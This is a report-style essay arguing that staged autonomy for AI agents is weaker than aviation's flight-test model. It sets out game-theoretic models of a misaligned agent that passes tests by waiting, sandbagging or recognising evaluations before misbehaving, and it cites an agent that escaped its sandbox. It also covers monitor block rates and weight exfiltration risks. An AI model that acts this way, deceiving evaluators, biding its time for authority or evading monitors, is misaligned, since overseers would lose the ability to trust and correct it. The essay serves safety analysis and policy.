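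Now suppose the misaligned assistant recognises every test. It writes secure code 1,000 times during testing and insecure code 10,000 times afterwards. Its clean record is no evidence of whether it is misaligned, as with the agent at step 3 that behaves well in every test, so the chance of misalignment stays at 50 per cent.

The interesting case is the one where tests and real tasks look identical to the assistant. It then has to use a single fault rate, p, for both. Kovařík and colleagues treat it as choosing the rate that serves its aims best. In the simplest version, each fault in real use is worth 1 to the assistant, while secure work is worth nothing and so is never being used at all. The expected value of a fault rate is the chance of passing multiplied by the number of faults afterwards:

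V(p) = (1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p

A higher rate means more faults if the assistant gets through and a smaller chance of getting through. The best compromise is where the slope of V is zero, which happens when:

(1 − p) = 1000p, so p = 1/1001

At that rate the assistant passes with probability (1000/1001)^1000, or about 37 per cent, and then causes about 10 faults in its 10,000 tasks. Bayes' rule gives the updated chance of misalignment after a clean record:

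(0.5 × 0.368) ÷ (0.5 × 0.368 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.368 ÷ 1.368 ≈ 0.27

So even perfectly realistic tests only lower the chance from 50 to 27 per cent. They reduce the damage much more, since a misaligned assistant that passes them causes 10 faults instead of 10,000.

The same formula shows what happens if the company changes the number of tests.

| Number of tests | Best fault rate for a misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Faults in 10,000 uses |
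|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 11 | 39% | 28% | 909 |
| 100 | 1 in 101 | 37% | 27% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,001 | 37% | 27% | 1 |

Increasing the number of tests from 100 to 10,000 barely changes how suspicious the company should be of an assistant that has passed, because a misaligned assistant responds by misbehaving less often, which keeps its chance of passing about the same. The extra tests do reduce faults a hundredfold. A flight tester would expect more tests to bring both fewer faults and less suspicion, because an aircraft doesn't become more careful when the test programme gets longer.

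The model comes from *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024), which calls the two effects screening (catching a misaligned AI during testing) and disciplining (making it behave afterwards). The general version of the model is more hopeful than the table. In it, a developer who commits in advance to a testing scheme can screen or discipline as well as it likes by adding tests, provided the AI can't remember whether it has already been through them.

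Discipline can even prevent every fault. If the assistant gets some value from doing secure work in real use, perhaps because it prefers being used to being scrapped, its best fault rate falls. That rate reaches zero once the value of secure work is 1/1001 of the value of a fault. The company then learns nothing about the misaligned assistant's aims from its clean record, but within the model this doesn't matter, because the assistant passes every time and never causes any harm.

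This objection would matter a great deal in a staged programme. An agent that behaves well only because it can't tell real use from a test may behave differently once it can. Each stage of autonomy deliberately differs from the last, and an agent could notice the longer tasks, wider permissions and lighter supervision.

### When an agent recognises only some situations

Real agents are likely to recognise some tests but not others. Kovařík and colleagues consider an assistant that, on each task, sees either conclusive evidence of whether it is being tested or no evidence at all. The result depends on whether the conclusive evidence appears in tests or in real use.

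Suppose one real task in 100 involves a long history with a live customer that no tester could fake. (The numbers here are this report's own, put into the same model.) The misaligned assistant can write insecure code on those tasks and secure code on all others. It then passes every test and causes about 100 faults in real use. The 1,000 tests were almost certain to catch a 1 per cent fault rate when the rate was fixed, but here they never catch it, so the chance of misalignment stays at 50 per cent.

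The assistant could cause more faults by also gambling on the ambiguous tasks, but it would then risk losing the 100 safe opportunities. With 1,000 tests, waiting is better for the assistant if more than about one real task in 1,000 can't be mistaken for a test. With 10,000 tests, the threshold drops to about one in 10,000. Extra tests can therefore lead a misaligned agent to stop gambling, which tests sometimes catch, and wait for opportunities that no test can detect.

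The company does better when the giveaways are in the tests. If the assistant recognises 990 of the 1,000 tests, those 990 are useless, but it still has to pass the other ten. This puts the company in the first row of the table, where it lets through a misaligned assistant about 39 per cent of the time and suffers some 909 faults when it does. More tests that the assistant doesn't recognise would help. Chen and colleagues likewise find that screening can still work when an AI has some information about whether a task is real.

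Kovařík and colleagues argue in *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* (2026) that an agent's ability to recognise real use is more dangerous than its ability to recognise tests. An agent that misbehaves unless it notices a test will be caught by the first test it misses, but one that behaves well unless it is sure of real use can avoid this without any skill at spotting tests. They add that the line between testing and use is only a stand-in for what should matter to a strategic agent, which is whether an action could backfire, for example by leading to retraining or a loss of privileges.

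The company in the model notices every fault, but a real company might not, and a deliberate security hole can look like an honest mistake. An agent that could disguise its faults well enough could misbehave during tests and still pass, so the quality of the inspection limits what any number of tests can achieve.

### Why good conduct at one step may mean waiting for the next

The company in this model makes one decision, while staged autonomy involves a series of them. A strategic agent with aims of its own might behave well at step 2 because misbehaving there would keep it from reaching step 4.

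Cotra (2023), in *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, describes how an agent could come to act differently when it is tested. She uses "situational awareness" to mean an AI model's understanding that it is a model, how its makers train it and what they want from it. Suppose a model with plenty of this understanding tries to get as much reward as it can from its training process. While people are in control, it does so mostly by being helpful. If it later has wide access to the world and people can no longer correct it, it might get the most reward by seizing the computers that assign the reward. Many other aims would give it a similar reason to avoid trouble while people are in control.

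In Cotra's account, the model keeps track of how much power people still have over it. It may continue to behave well long after its release because it expects misconduct to lead to retraining. So a few months of trouble-free real use at step 3 of a staged programme wouldn't rule out this possibility either.

She gives examples of encouraging results that fit both a safe model and a patient one. In one, larger models need fewer and fewer examples before they pass a safety test. This could be because larger models are naturally inclined to be safe, or because they work out more quickly what the testers want. In another, reviewers check a model's code at ten levels of care, from a quick glance to a long inspection by an expert. Training teaches the model to avoid tricks that a level-three reviewer would catch, and it also avoids tricks that only a level-nine reviewer would catch. But somebody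 had to carry out a level-nine review to get this result, and a model that expected one might have behaved the same way. So although the result looks like the evidence a staged programme needs, it may not show that good conduct has spread beyond the supervision that produced it.

An example made up for this report shows how strong the reason to wait can be. An agent can misbehave once and then loses all its authority. Misbehaving is worth 1 to it at the first stage, 10 at the second and 100 at the third, because each stage offers more to gain. If it behaves well, it has an 80 per cent chance of promotion to the next stage and a 20 per cent chance of being retired by the developer.

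| Stage at which the agent misbehaves | Value if it gets there | Chance of getting there | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| 3 | 100 | 64% | 64 |

The agent does best by behaving perfectly at the first two stages. It is therefore certain to have a clean record there, so the developer knows no more about its aims at the second promotion than at the start.

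Dividing the climb into 30 smaller stages, as a flight tester would be inclined to do, wouldn't by itself remove an agent's reason to wait until the top to misbehave. If misbehaving is worth 1 to the agent at the bottom and 100 at the top, waiting is better for it unless its chance of reaching the top is below 1 in 100. An honest agent with the same clean record has the same chance of promotion, so a developer who relied on low odds of promotion to discourage waiting would have to turn away more than 99 out of every 100 honest agents.

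Closer monitoring at the last stage works better. If monitoring at stage 3 stopped nine attempts out of ten, the agent's expected value from waiting until then would drop from 64 to 6.4. The agent would do better to misbehave at stage 2, which is worth 8, and the developer would face the misbehavior with a tenth as much at stake. Staged autonomy as people usually describe it does the opposite, because an agent that behaves well earns lighter supervision.

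### What economists know about starting small

Economists have studied this problem in people for decades. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone who must decide whether to trust a person with unknown motives. That person can build a reputation by acting reliably, and Sobel works out when it is in their interest to exploit it. In a study of how governments exploit sources of secret intelligence, Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note that trust-building typically comes before exploitation in models of this kind.

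But there is also a respectable economic case for staging. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* models two partners who are unsure of each other and choose together how much is at stake. In the best outcomes they generally start small and let the stakes grow, and good and bad partners separate quickly. Good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first. A research grant summary on Grantome explains that a party that wouldn't benefit from long-term cooperation may be induced to cheat early, while little is at stake. Countries reduce their weapons in phases partly for this reason.

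The two sets of results differ in what a bad partner loses by waiting. A swindler needs money in the meantime and may prefer a small theft now to a large one in ten years. It is hard to say what an AI agent would lose, except that a newer model might replace it before its chance comes. That risk is considerable because developers often replace their models, but it would be a weaker reason to hurry if the agent expected its successor to have the same aims.

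*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) uses evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that do well become more common. One strategy in its model cooperates until its partner stops checking, then defects. The paper compares this to an AI system that behaves well until its developer relaxes oversight. A rival strategy that checks less after a long enough spell of cooperation, but still checks now and then, does well against it. This offers some encouragement to developers running a staged programme, who could likewise reduce checks when they promote an agent without ending them.

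### What the argument requires

The objection assumes an agent with aims that outlast the test. Kovařík and colleagues find that testing becomes uninformative when an AI is strategic, can tell tests from real use and cares only about what happens in real use. An agent that cares only about finishing its current task has no reason to hold back during a test, so it will cheat if cheating helps, and testers can catch it. OpenAI's long-running model, which got out of its sandbox to post a contest entry and described its workarounds to the user, seems closer to this kind. The incident is mildly reassuring about that model, but it is poor evidence about how common it is for agents to wait until real use to misbehave, because an agent that was waiting would not have produced an incident for OpenAI to find.

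Ofria's organisms complicate the requirement, since they passed tests selectively without having any aims. Kovařík and colleagues mention a similar case in farming, where weeds have evolved to look like crops because people pull up the ones that don't. This kind of selection can explain why an AI system might behave well on familiar tests. It explains less convincingly why an agent would wait until the final stage to act differently, because selection works on situations that have already occurred, and no agent has yet been through the final stage of a programme that is still being planned. Waiting seems to need something closer to foresight. OpenAI says that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, but that is far less than a plan to behave well until promotion.

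The numbers also depend on what the company believed beforehand. If it had put the chance of misalignment at 1 per cent rather than 50, its estimate would fall to about 0.4 per cent after 1,000 tests that the agent could not tell from real use, and would stay at 1 per cent if the agent recognised them all. When tests give so little information, people who disagreed before them will still disagree afterwards, which may partly explain why Decker and Alexander draw opposite conclusions about the same AI systems. Kovařík and colleagues warn against taking their models too literally. For instance, testing cannot make the harm as small as one likes if an agent can disguise its faults or be sure that it is in real use, though the table might suggest otherwise.

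The objection applies much less to tests of ability. An agent can't pretend to have a skill it lacks, so if it repairs a difficult fault in a test, it can repair faults that difficult, even if it knew it was being tested. A company that worries about insecure code only because the assistant might be incompetent can learn a lot from ordinary testing. Failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may be sandbagging. If it fails to break into a test network, that doesn't show that it couldn't break into a real one. Envelope expansion tests both whether an aircraft can do something and whether it will do it safely. For an agent, the objection leaves only successful tests of ability unaffected.

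The objection also doesn't depend on machines having minds. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Kovařík and colleagues list similar cases, including smartphones that run faster during common benchmark tests and HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges until a pre-programmed change took effect several months after an update.

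The main limit of the comparison is that people built those products to behave that way. Santos-Grueiro also produced the behaviour deliberately, by training a small version of Meta's Llama model to respond to signs of testing. The model complied perfectly when prompts contained explicit signs of an evaluation, but its behaviour diverged when they only implied one. He used a standard training method and no harmful material, so the behaviour is evidently easy to produce on purpose. The demonstration doesn't show how often it appears when nobody is trying to produce it.

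Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught Volkswagen by testing cars on real roads and by working out what the software was doing. He doubts that either method would work for AI. Developers can't read a model's aims from its weights as an engineer might read a program, and nobody should give an AI system a real opportunity to seize power as a test. At the lower steps, though, a developer can do something like the road test on a coding agent by inspecting its everyday work. Karnofsky's doubt applies fully only at the steps where even one failure would be too harmful to allow.

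## The objection that an agent's failures reach beyond the people testing it

A staged programme expects some failures and takes small steps so that they happen while little is at stake. This only works if little is at stake for everyone a failure could affect. The second objection to the aviation model is that an AI agent's failures can often do serious harm to people outside the test. This objection would apply even if agents behaved the same way in tests as in real use, because an ordinary mistake could cause that harm.

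A test crew knows and accepts the risk. A crash is visible, does most of its damage in one place, and is over within minutes. An agent working inside an AI developer can fail unnoticed in a file that other people then copy, and the people it harms may never have heard of the agent.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a powerful model can endanger the public before anyone outside the company uses it. Someone may steal the model, employees may misuse it, or it may pursue unintended aims while the company is training or using it. METR adds that a company developing models in secret exposes people to these risks without their knowledge or consent. A test shortly before release comes too late to prevent any of this, though METR accepts that testing before release suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such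 as cars and children's toys.

Even the company's own staff may know less about the risks than a test pilot does. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out that employees who use an internal model may not fully know its dangerous abilities. They recommend giving those employees a written account of the model before they start using it.

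### The scale of internal use

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published unusually detailed figures on its internal use of AI, all of which it measured itself. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Merging a change means adding it to the shared code that the rest of the company uses.

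Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The company says Claude is not fully autonomous in any area it measured. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. That is far more copies than the top step of the illustrative ladder for a coding agent allowed, though these agents were supervised more closely.

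The LessWrong post *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* warned that companies seemed to leave most of their internal use unmonitored. At least one company, Anthropic, now describes extensive monitoring. Mint reports that, according to Anthropic, an automated monitor checks every action by these agents before they carry it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

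The number of blocked decisions doesn't show how many harmful ones got through. For example, if the monitor caught 99 of every 100 harmful decisions and never blocked a harmless one, about 215 harmful decisions would have got through in August. Most might have been trivial, but an outsider would have no way to tell whether they were.

An outside review by METR in November 2026 helped only partly. After examining Anthropic's internal data, METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* puts METR's range at 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. It also reports that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, so the 26 per cent figure shouldn't be read as a quarter of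 the research running unattended.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR warned that readers would have to trust its judgement more than usual. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold them, but the people exposed to the risk then have to rely on a summary. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes evidence about automated AI research in general as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary company disclosures.

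### Model weights

An aircraft parked in a hangar endangers almost nobody, but a thief can copy a model's weights even when no agent is running. METR therefore treats training a powerful model as harder to reverse than using one. A company can stop using a model at once, but the risk of theft remains as long as it keeps the weights.

Agents add to this risk. An agent doing research at step 4 of the ladder may need access to the weights, and it could send a copy outside the company on purpose or leave a backup in a folder open to the internet. It could also make theft easier by mistake while writing security code. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* reports that developers already use their own models for this work.

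The copy may also be more dangerous than the public product. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that developers often use "helpful-only" models internally, which they design to comply with any request. A criminal who obtained one wouldn't have to get past the public version's refusals.

If a model's weights leaked, the main victims would be the people attacked or defrauded by whoever obtained them. The developer might not notice for months, or ever, because copying the weights leaves the original in place. It might learn of the theft only from records of the transfer or from an attack that used the model.

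The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy of a model. It can cut off customers who use the model through its own servers, but it can't do this for weights on somebody else's machines. Police might seize one set of computers without knowing whether another copy exists. The harm has limits, since a large model needs a lot of computing power and defenders may later have better models. But those limits depend on the thief's resources and other people's defences, which the developer doesn't control.

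### Codebases, and one change followed to its users

A flaw in code is easier to correct, but it can reach many more people before anyone finds it. In an invented example, an AI developer that also sells a software toolkit asks a coding agent at step 3 to speed up the part of the toolkit that checks whether a person may open a file. The agent makes the program store and reuse each answer for 24 hours instead of checking every time.

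The change passes its tests, which confirm that people with permission can still open their files. But no test checks whether a person who has just lost permission can still open the files. Reviewers read only a sample of the agent's changes, and this one isn't in the sample.

| Who is affected | How the change reaches them | What happens | Did they accept the risk? | Can the developer undo it? |
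|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer who set the task | She uses the new version | Files open faster, and she notices no problem | Yes | Yes, within minutes |
| Other teams at the developer | Twelve internal services use the same code | A contractor can read files for up to a day after leaving | Their employer did | It can repair the services, but not take back what the contractor read |
| 2,000 business customers | They install the toolkit's next release | Dismissed staff keep their access for up to a day | They accepted the software's terms, probably without knowing about the agent | Only if each customer installs a repair |
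| Patients of a clinic that uses the toolkit | The clinic keeps their records with it | A dismissed receptionist copies the records | No | No |

Suppose a customer discovers the flaw after five months. The repair takes one line, and the developer publishes it the same day. If half of the customers who still have the flaw install the repair each month, the number exposed after six months is:

2,000 × (1/2)^6 ≈ 31

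Those 31 customers may be in more danger than before, because attackers can use the published patch to find the flaw. The patients have no patch to install, and the receptionist still has their records.

Slow repairs are a problem. Anthropic says its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks of one project, and that the bottleneck in defence has moved from finding flaws to patching them. These discoveries also count in favour of agents, which can find old flaws as well as add new ones.

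Human programmers also ship flaws to people who never agreed to the risk. Anthropic found that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai before they reached users. This is evidence that AI review helps, but about two-thirds of those bugs would still have reached users.

Agents increase the amount of code that somebody has to check. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If the rate of serious bugs per line had stayed the same and automated review had removed a third of them, about 5.3 times as many serious bugs would still reach users. This is a rough illustration, because Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate productivity and says the quality of Claude's code is improving. Better code on average wouldn't by itself keep the total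 number of bugs from rising. The company expects human review to become a bottleneck if people can't keep up with what Claude writes.

### Research that shapes later models

A research error can affect systems that don't exist yet. Suppose an agent tests a filter meant to remove instructions for making weapons from a model's training data. By mistake, it runs the test on text that another filter has already cleaned, so the new filter appears to work almost perfectly. The company then uses the new filter alone to prepare the data for its next model.

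A false result first harms the researchers who waste time on it, but the more serious harm falls on anyone a user of the next model helps to attack. The error could last for a generation of models, until somebody repeats the experiment or the model's behavior shows what it learned. The company could then retrain the model at great expense. It would also have to check any code or experiments the flawed model had produced for its successor, if it could still identify them.

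Anthropic gives a real example of why such results need checking, although nobody tampered with the results in this case. In a project published in April 2026, agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the results of weak supervision and those of training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

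The method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic uses in its products. Anthropic reported this limit itself, as researchers should. A company that skipped the check might have relied on an AI supervision method that worked only on small models.

Deliberate tampering would be harder to find, because the agent could choose an error that nobody was likely to check. Stix and colleagues worry that companies could unknowingly use a scheming AI system, one that covertly pursues its own aims, to automate research or even to replace safety researchers. An agent with a reason to wait for greater authority, like the one in the previous section, might find its best opportunity in such research.

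Research errors can also damage the staged programme itself. According to *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, developers use unreleased models to analyse the results of safety tests. An AI model may help interpret the evidence used to decide whether it or its successor gets more authority, whereas a wing doesn't calculate its own damping. A mistake in that analysis could make an unsafe next step look safe.

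### What the law requires before release

US aviation law deals with much of the risk to outsiders by controlling where test flights take place. A manufacturer needs an experimental airworthiness certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration to fly a new kind of aircraft during development. Stix and colleagues explain that the applicant must state the expected time or number of flights and the area they will cover, and must provide any information the agency finds necessary to protect the public. The manufacturer can use the certificate only for its stated purpose, and the aircraft can't leave the designated area or fly over densely populated areas.

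Even so, Stix and colleagues put aircraft and test reactors in an appendix to their study of internal deployment, because threats from testing them are usually "more localized". Their main comparison is with dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, where an accident can spread quickly and is hard to put right. That comparison seems to fit the three channels above better.

The objection also suggests different rules. US law requires registration before anyone can possess certain dangerous biological agents. That is a sensible precedent for model weights, since thieves can steal them from storage. A company that wants to test-market a new chemical must tell the Environmental Protection Agency the maximum number of people it may expose. The developer in the example above set no comparable limit before its code reached 2,000 customers.

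California and New York both have laws that address internal deployment directly. Kwon and Casper reviewed California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as of January 2026, and the New York law takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers of the most advanced models to:

- describe how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight
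- review those assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company
- send the authorities confidential summaries of their assessments every quarter
- report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury

Neither law defines "extensively", so it is unclear when ordinary development becomes use that a company must review. The authorities receive summaries instead of the test data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for independently verifying those summaries. New York makes developers register, and California protects some employees who report risks. These laws help officials learn about internal use, but as Kwon and Casper describe them, they don't limit that use to an approved purpose and area the way the aviation certificate does.

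EU law is less clear. The AI Act applies to a system that a company puts into service for its "own use", which could include internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that the Act could apply unless a company developed and deployed the system solely for scientific research and development. It adds that research and testing before internal deployment arguably fall outside the Act. Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up commercial model development shouldn't count as purely scientific research, but say that important boundaries remain untested.

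Even if the Act covers an internal model, officials might not learn much about it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, but to submit detailed model reports only when they place a model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators would therefore mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

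The aviation certificate also has a clear starting point because everyone knows when an aircraft first flies, but a model can move gradually from experiments into everyday work. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and changes daily in February. By March it may be much more capable, even though the company judged each change too small to report.

Independent inspection could fill part of this gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine internal deployment as well as public products, with secure access to confidential information, and that their findings expire when the underlying assumptions no longer hold. Such audits would give outsiders a better basis for trust, but they couldn't recall leaked model weights.

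### Test flights also endanger outsiders, and most agent work is reversible

Test flights can also endanger outsiders, which weakens the contrast with aviation. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* compared AI developers to laboratories testing pathogens. A reader suggested test planes as a better comparison, because engineers can test an aeroplane's parts indoors but eventually have to fly the whole aeroplane, which can then damage its surroundings. The author replied that the pathogen comparison also conveyed the danger of irreparably losing containment.

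Test flights can also harm outsiders, which is why they are banned over densely populated areas. But a crash doesn't make copies of itself, and regulators can greatly reduce the danger to outsiders by keeping the aircraft away from them. The nearest equivalent for an agent is to restrict its network access and which customers receive its code. That could help a lot, though tracing everywhere a piece of code has gone is harder than keeping an aircraft inside a marked area.

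A better reply is that most agent work is reversible. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code and can usually restore one with a single command. They can delete a sandbox and start again. A test pilot cannot undo a crash, so for much everyday work, a coding agent is safer to experiment with than an aircraft.

However, somebody has to notice a mistake before undoing it, and restoring the code doesn't reverse what happened in the meantime, as OpenAI found when it withdrew its model's GitHub post. A high share of reversible actions can also be misleading. If one in 100,000 of the billion decisions that Anthropic's monitor analysed in August had been irreversible, that would still have been 10,000 irreversible decisions. Most might have been harmless emails, but one that released a model's weights would matter more than all the others.

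Developers can make more of the work reversible by keeping agents away from weights, having people repeat important experiments, and releasing code first to a small group of customers who have agreed to try early versions. At step 3, these precautions could reduce the danger to roughly that of ordinary software development. They are much harder to apply at step 4, where the agent's job includes working with weights and training code.

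They would also sacrifice some of the speed that makes agents attractive, and a short delay might achieve little. In the file permissions example, delaying the change for a week would probably not have revealed a flaw that took five months to find. Giving the new version to only 20 volunteer customers for those five months would have kept the flaw from the other 1,980. But if the clinic had been one of the 20, its patients would still have been exposed to the flaw without being asked.

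## Whether current AI systems recognise tests and change their behaviour

The testing objection holds only if an agent can tell a test from real use, considers whether it is being tested without being asked, and behaves differently because of what it concludes. Researchers have measured all three in current AI systems. They have good evidence that systems can recognise many tests, much less evidence that this recognition changes their behaviour, and almost none that any system behaves well in order to gain more authority later.

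### Telling a test from real use when asked

The simplest experiment is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham and co-authors made the first systematic measurement of this kind in 2025, using nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

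Those figures are AUROC scores, which here measure the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing scores 0.5, and ranking every pair correctly scores 1.

Li and colleagues built a newer set of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the output was going to a user or to someone scoring it. Each model's rating for a transcript was the share of its answers that pointed to a test. AUROC scores for these ratings ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6.

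The newest model tested scored highest in each closed family (models whose weights the developer keeps private). OpenAI's scored 0.83 and Google's 0.87. Anthropic's rise from 0.76 with Haiku to 0.89 with Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret, because Opus is larger as well as newer. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which may well score higher.

Li and colleagues also found two biases in the earlier method. Needham and co-authors had chosen their questions because they worked well on GPT-4.1, then used the same questions for all the other models. This could understate another model's score by as much as 0.08.

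The other bias came from the real-use transcripts, which several AI models had helped to write. When six models judged one another's real conversations, all six rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. Which model wrote a conversation explained about 11 per cent of the variation in ratings, when it should have explained none. A judge's score could therefore depend partly on how it reacted to writing style. Together the two biases can be larger than the differences between models, so the ranking is less reliable than the finding that every model did much better than chance.

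Whether an AUROC of 0.89 is high enough to worry a tester depends on how selective an agent can be about when it misbehaves. The coding assistant from the earlier example has to pass 1,000 tests before it does 10,000 real tasks. Suppose its ratings of how real each task looks follow two bell curves of equal width, one for tests and one for real tasks. An AUROC of 0.89 then puts their centres about 1.7 standard deviations apart. If the assistant misbehaves only on tasks that look at least as real as the most realistic one in 10,000 tests, it has about a 90 per cent chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and it could still misbehave on about 236 real tasks. With an AUROC of 0.76, the same threshold would reduce that to about 33.

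This is only a rough guide, because it depends on the extreme ends of the curves, which 746 transcripts are too few to measure, and it assumes the agent knows where to set its threshold. But it suggests that an agent could pass a long series of tests without recognising most of them.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked. They also assume that models answer the questions honestly, which nobody has checked. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic doubt about Needham and co-authors' work. They point out that a program that can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes can't detect whether its own computer is indoors. Likewise, sorting other conversations into tests and real use doesn't show that a model recognises its own situation.

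The doubt is fair, but a model at work receives much the same kind of text as a model reading a transcript, so the information is available to it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for internal signs that six open-weight models recognise tests. They recorded the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads, on 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair mentioned a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The average difference between the activations for the two kinds of prompt gave a direction in each model's internal space. The position of other prompts along that direction separated benchmark questions from ordinary chats with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, where 0.5 is chance.

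In the two models whose training could be followed, the internal signal separating benchmark questions from ordinary chats existed before any training in how to behave as an assistant. Recognising tests may therefore be partly a by-product of learning from text, which contains many exam questions. But benchmark questions and ordinary chats also differ in subject and style, so the signal may partly reflect those differences.

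### Whether systems raise the question unasked

A model that can recognise a test might still never consider whether it is in one. The latest figures on whether models do consider this come from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document in which Anthropic describes the model and its tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a specific choice it made.

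Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. But cheema complains that the card's wording leaves the true prevalence unclear and gives almost no information about the direction or size of the effect. The direction matters because, as Li and colleagues note, a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has consequences. The 43 per cent of transcripts could include both kinds of behaviour.

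Most other figures count only spoken awareness, in which a model's answer or chain of thought (the reasoning many models write out before answering) mentions being tested. Developers usually have another AI model scan the reasoning for such remarks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports such rates, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic describes spoken awareness as significantly higher in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, in that model's system card. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate for Opus 4.7 of about 9 per cent of transcripts in one alignment test.

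Rates are often much lower elsewhere. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test less than 5 per cent of the time in every condition. When Heidari and colleagues gave their six models questions from an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses showed no stated awareness of being tested.

How often a model mentions a test also depends on its instructions. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open-weight models acting as agents in scenarios that tempted them to misbehave, and most of them almost never mentioned a test. Some capable models did, but they stopped when the researchers removed instructions that encouraged them to reflect on their own thinking. A high rate of such mentions may therefore be partly due to the prompt.

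### Why silence is weak evidence

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so how often models mention being tested is only a lower bound on how often they recognise a test. Donnelly and colleagues describe an example that the UK AI Security Institute found in two successive versions of Claude.

| Model | Identified a test when asked afterwards | Mentioned a test unasked |
|---|---|---|
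| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |

A developer who tracked only the right-hand column would think that awareness had fallen by nearly four-fifths. The left-hand column is also imperfect, because the question might prompt a model to notice something it had missed while working. Even so, the two measures moved in opposite directions, which would be hard to explain if spoken awareness were a reliable guide.

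Measurements of models' internal activity also suggest that they recognise some tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an Anthropic tool that turns this activity into words. It found signs that the model recognised a test in about 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, and in 16 per cent of a test of destructive coding. In real conversations that users had agreed to share, the figure was under 1 per cent. Because such suspicion is so rare in real use, a strategic agent could treat its absence as some evidence that the work was real. But the tool also found no suspicion in about three-quarters of the coding problems, so an agent that misbehaved whenever it didn't suspect a test would often misbehave during tests.

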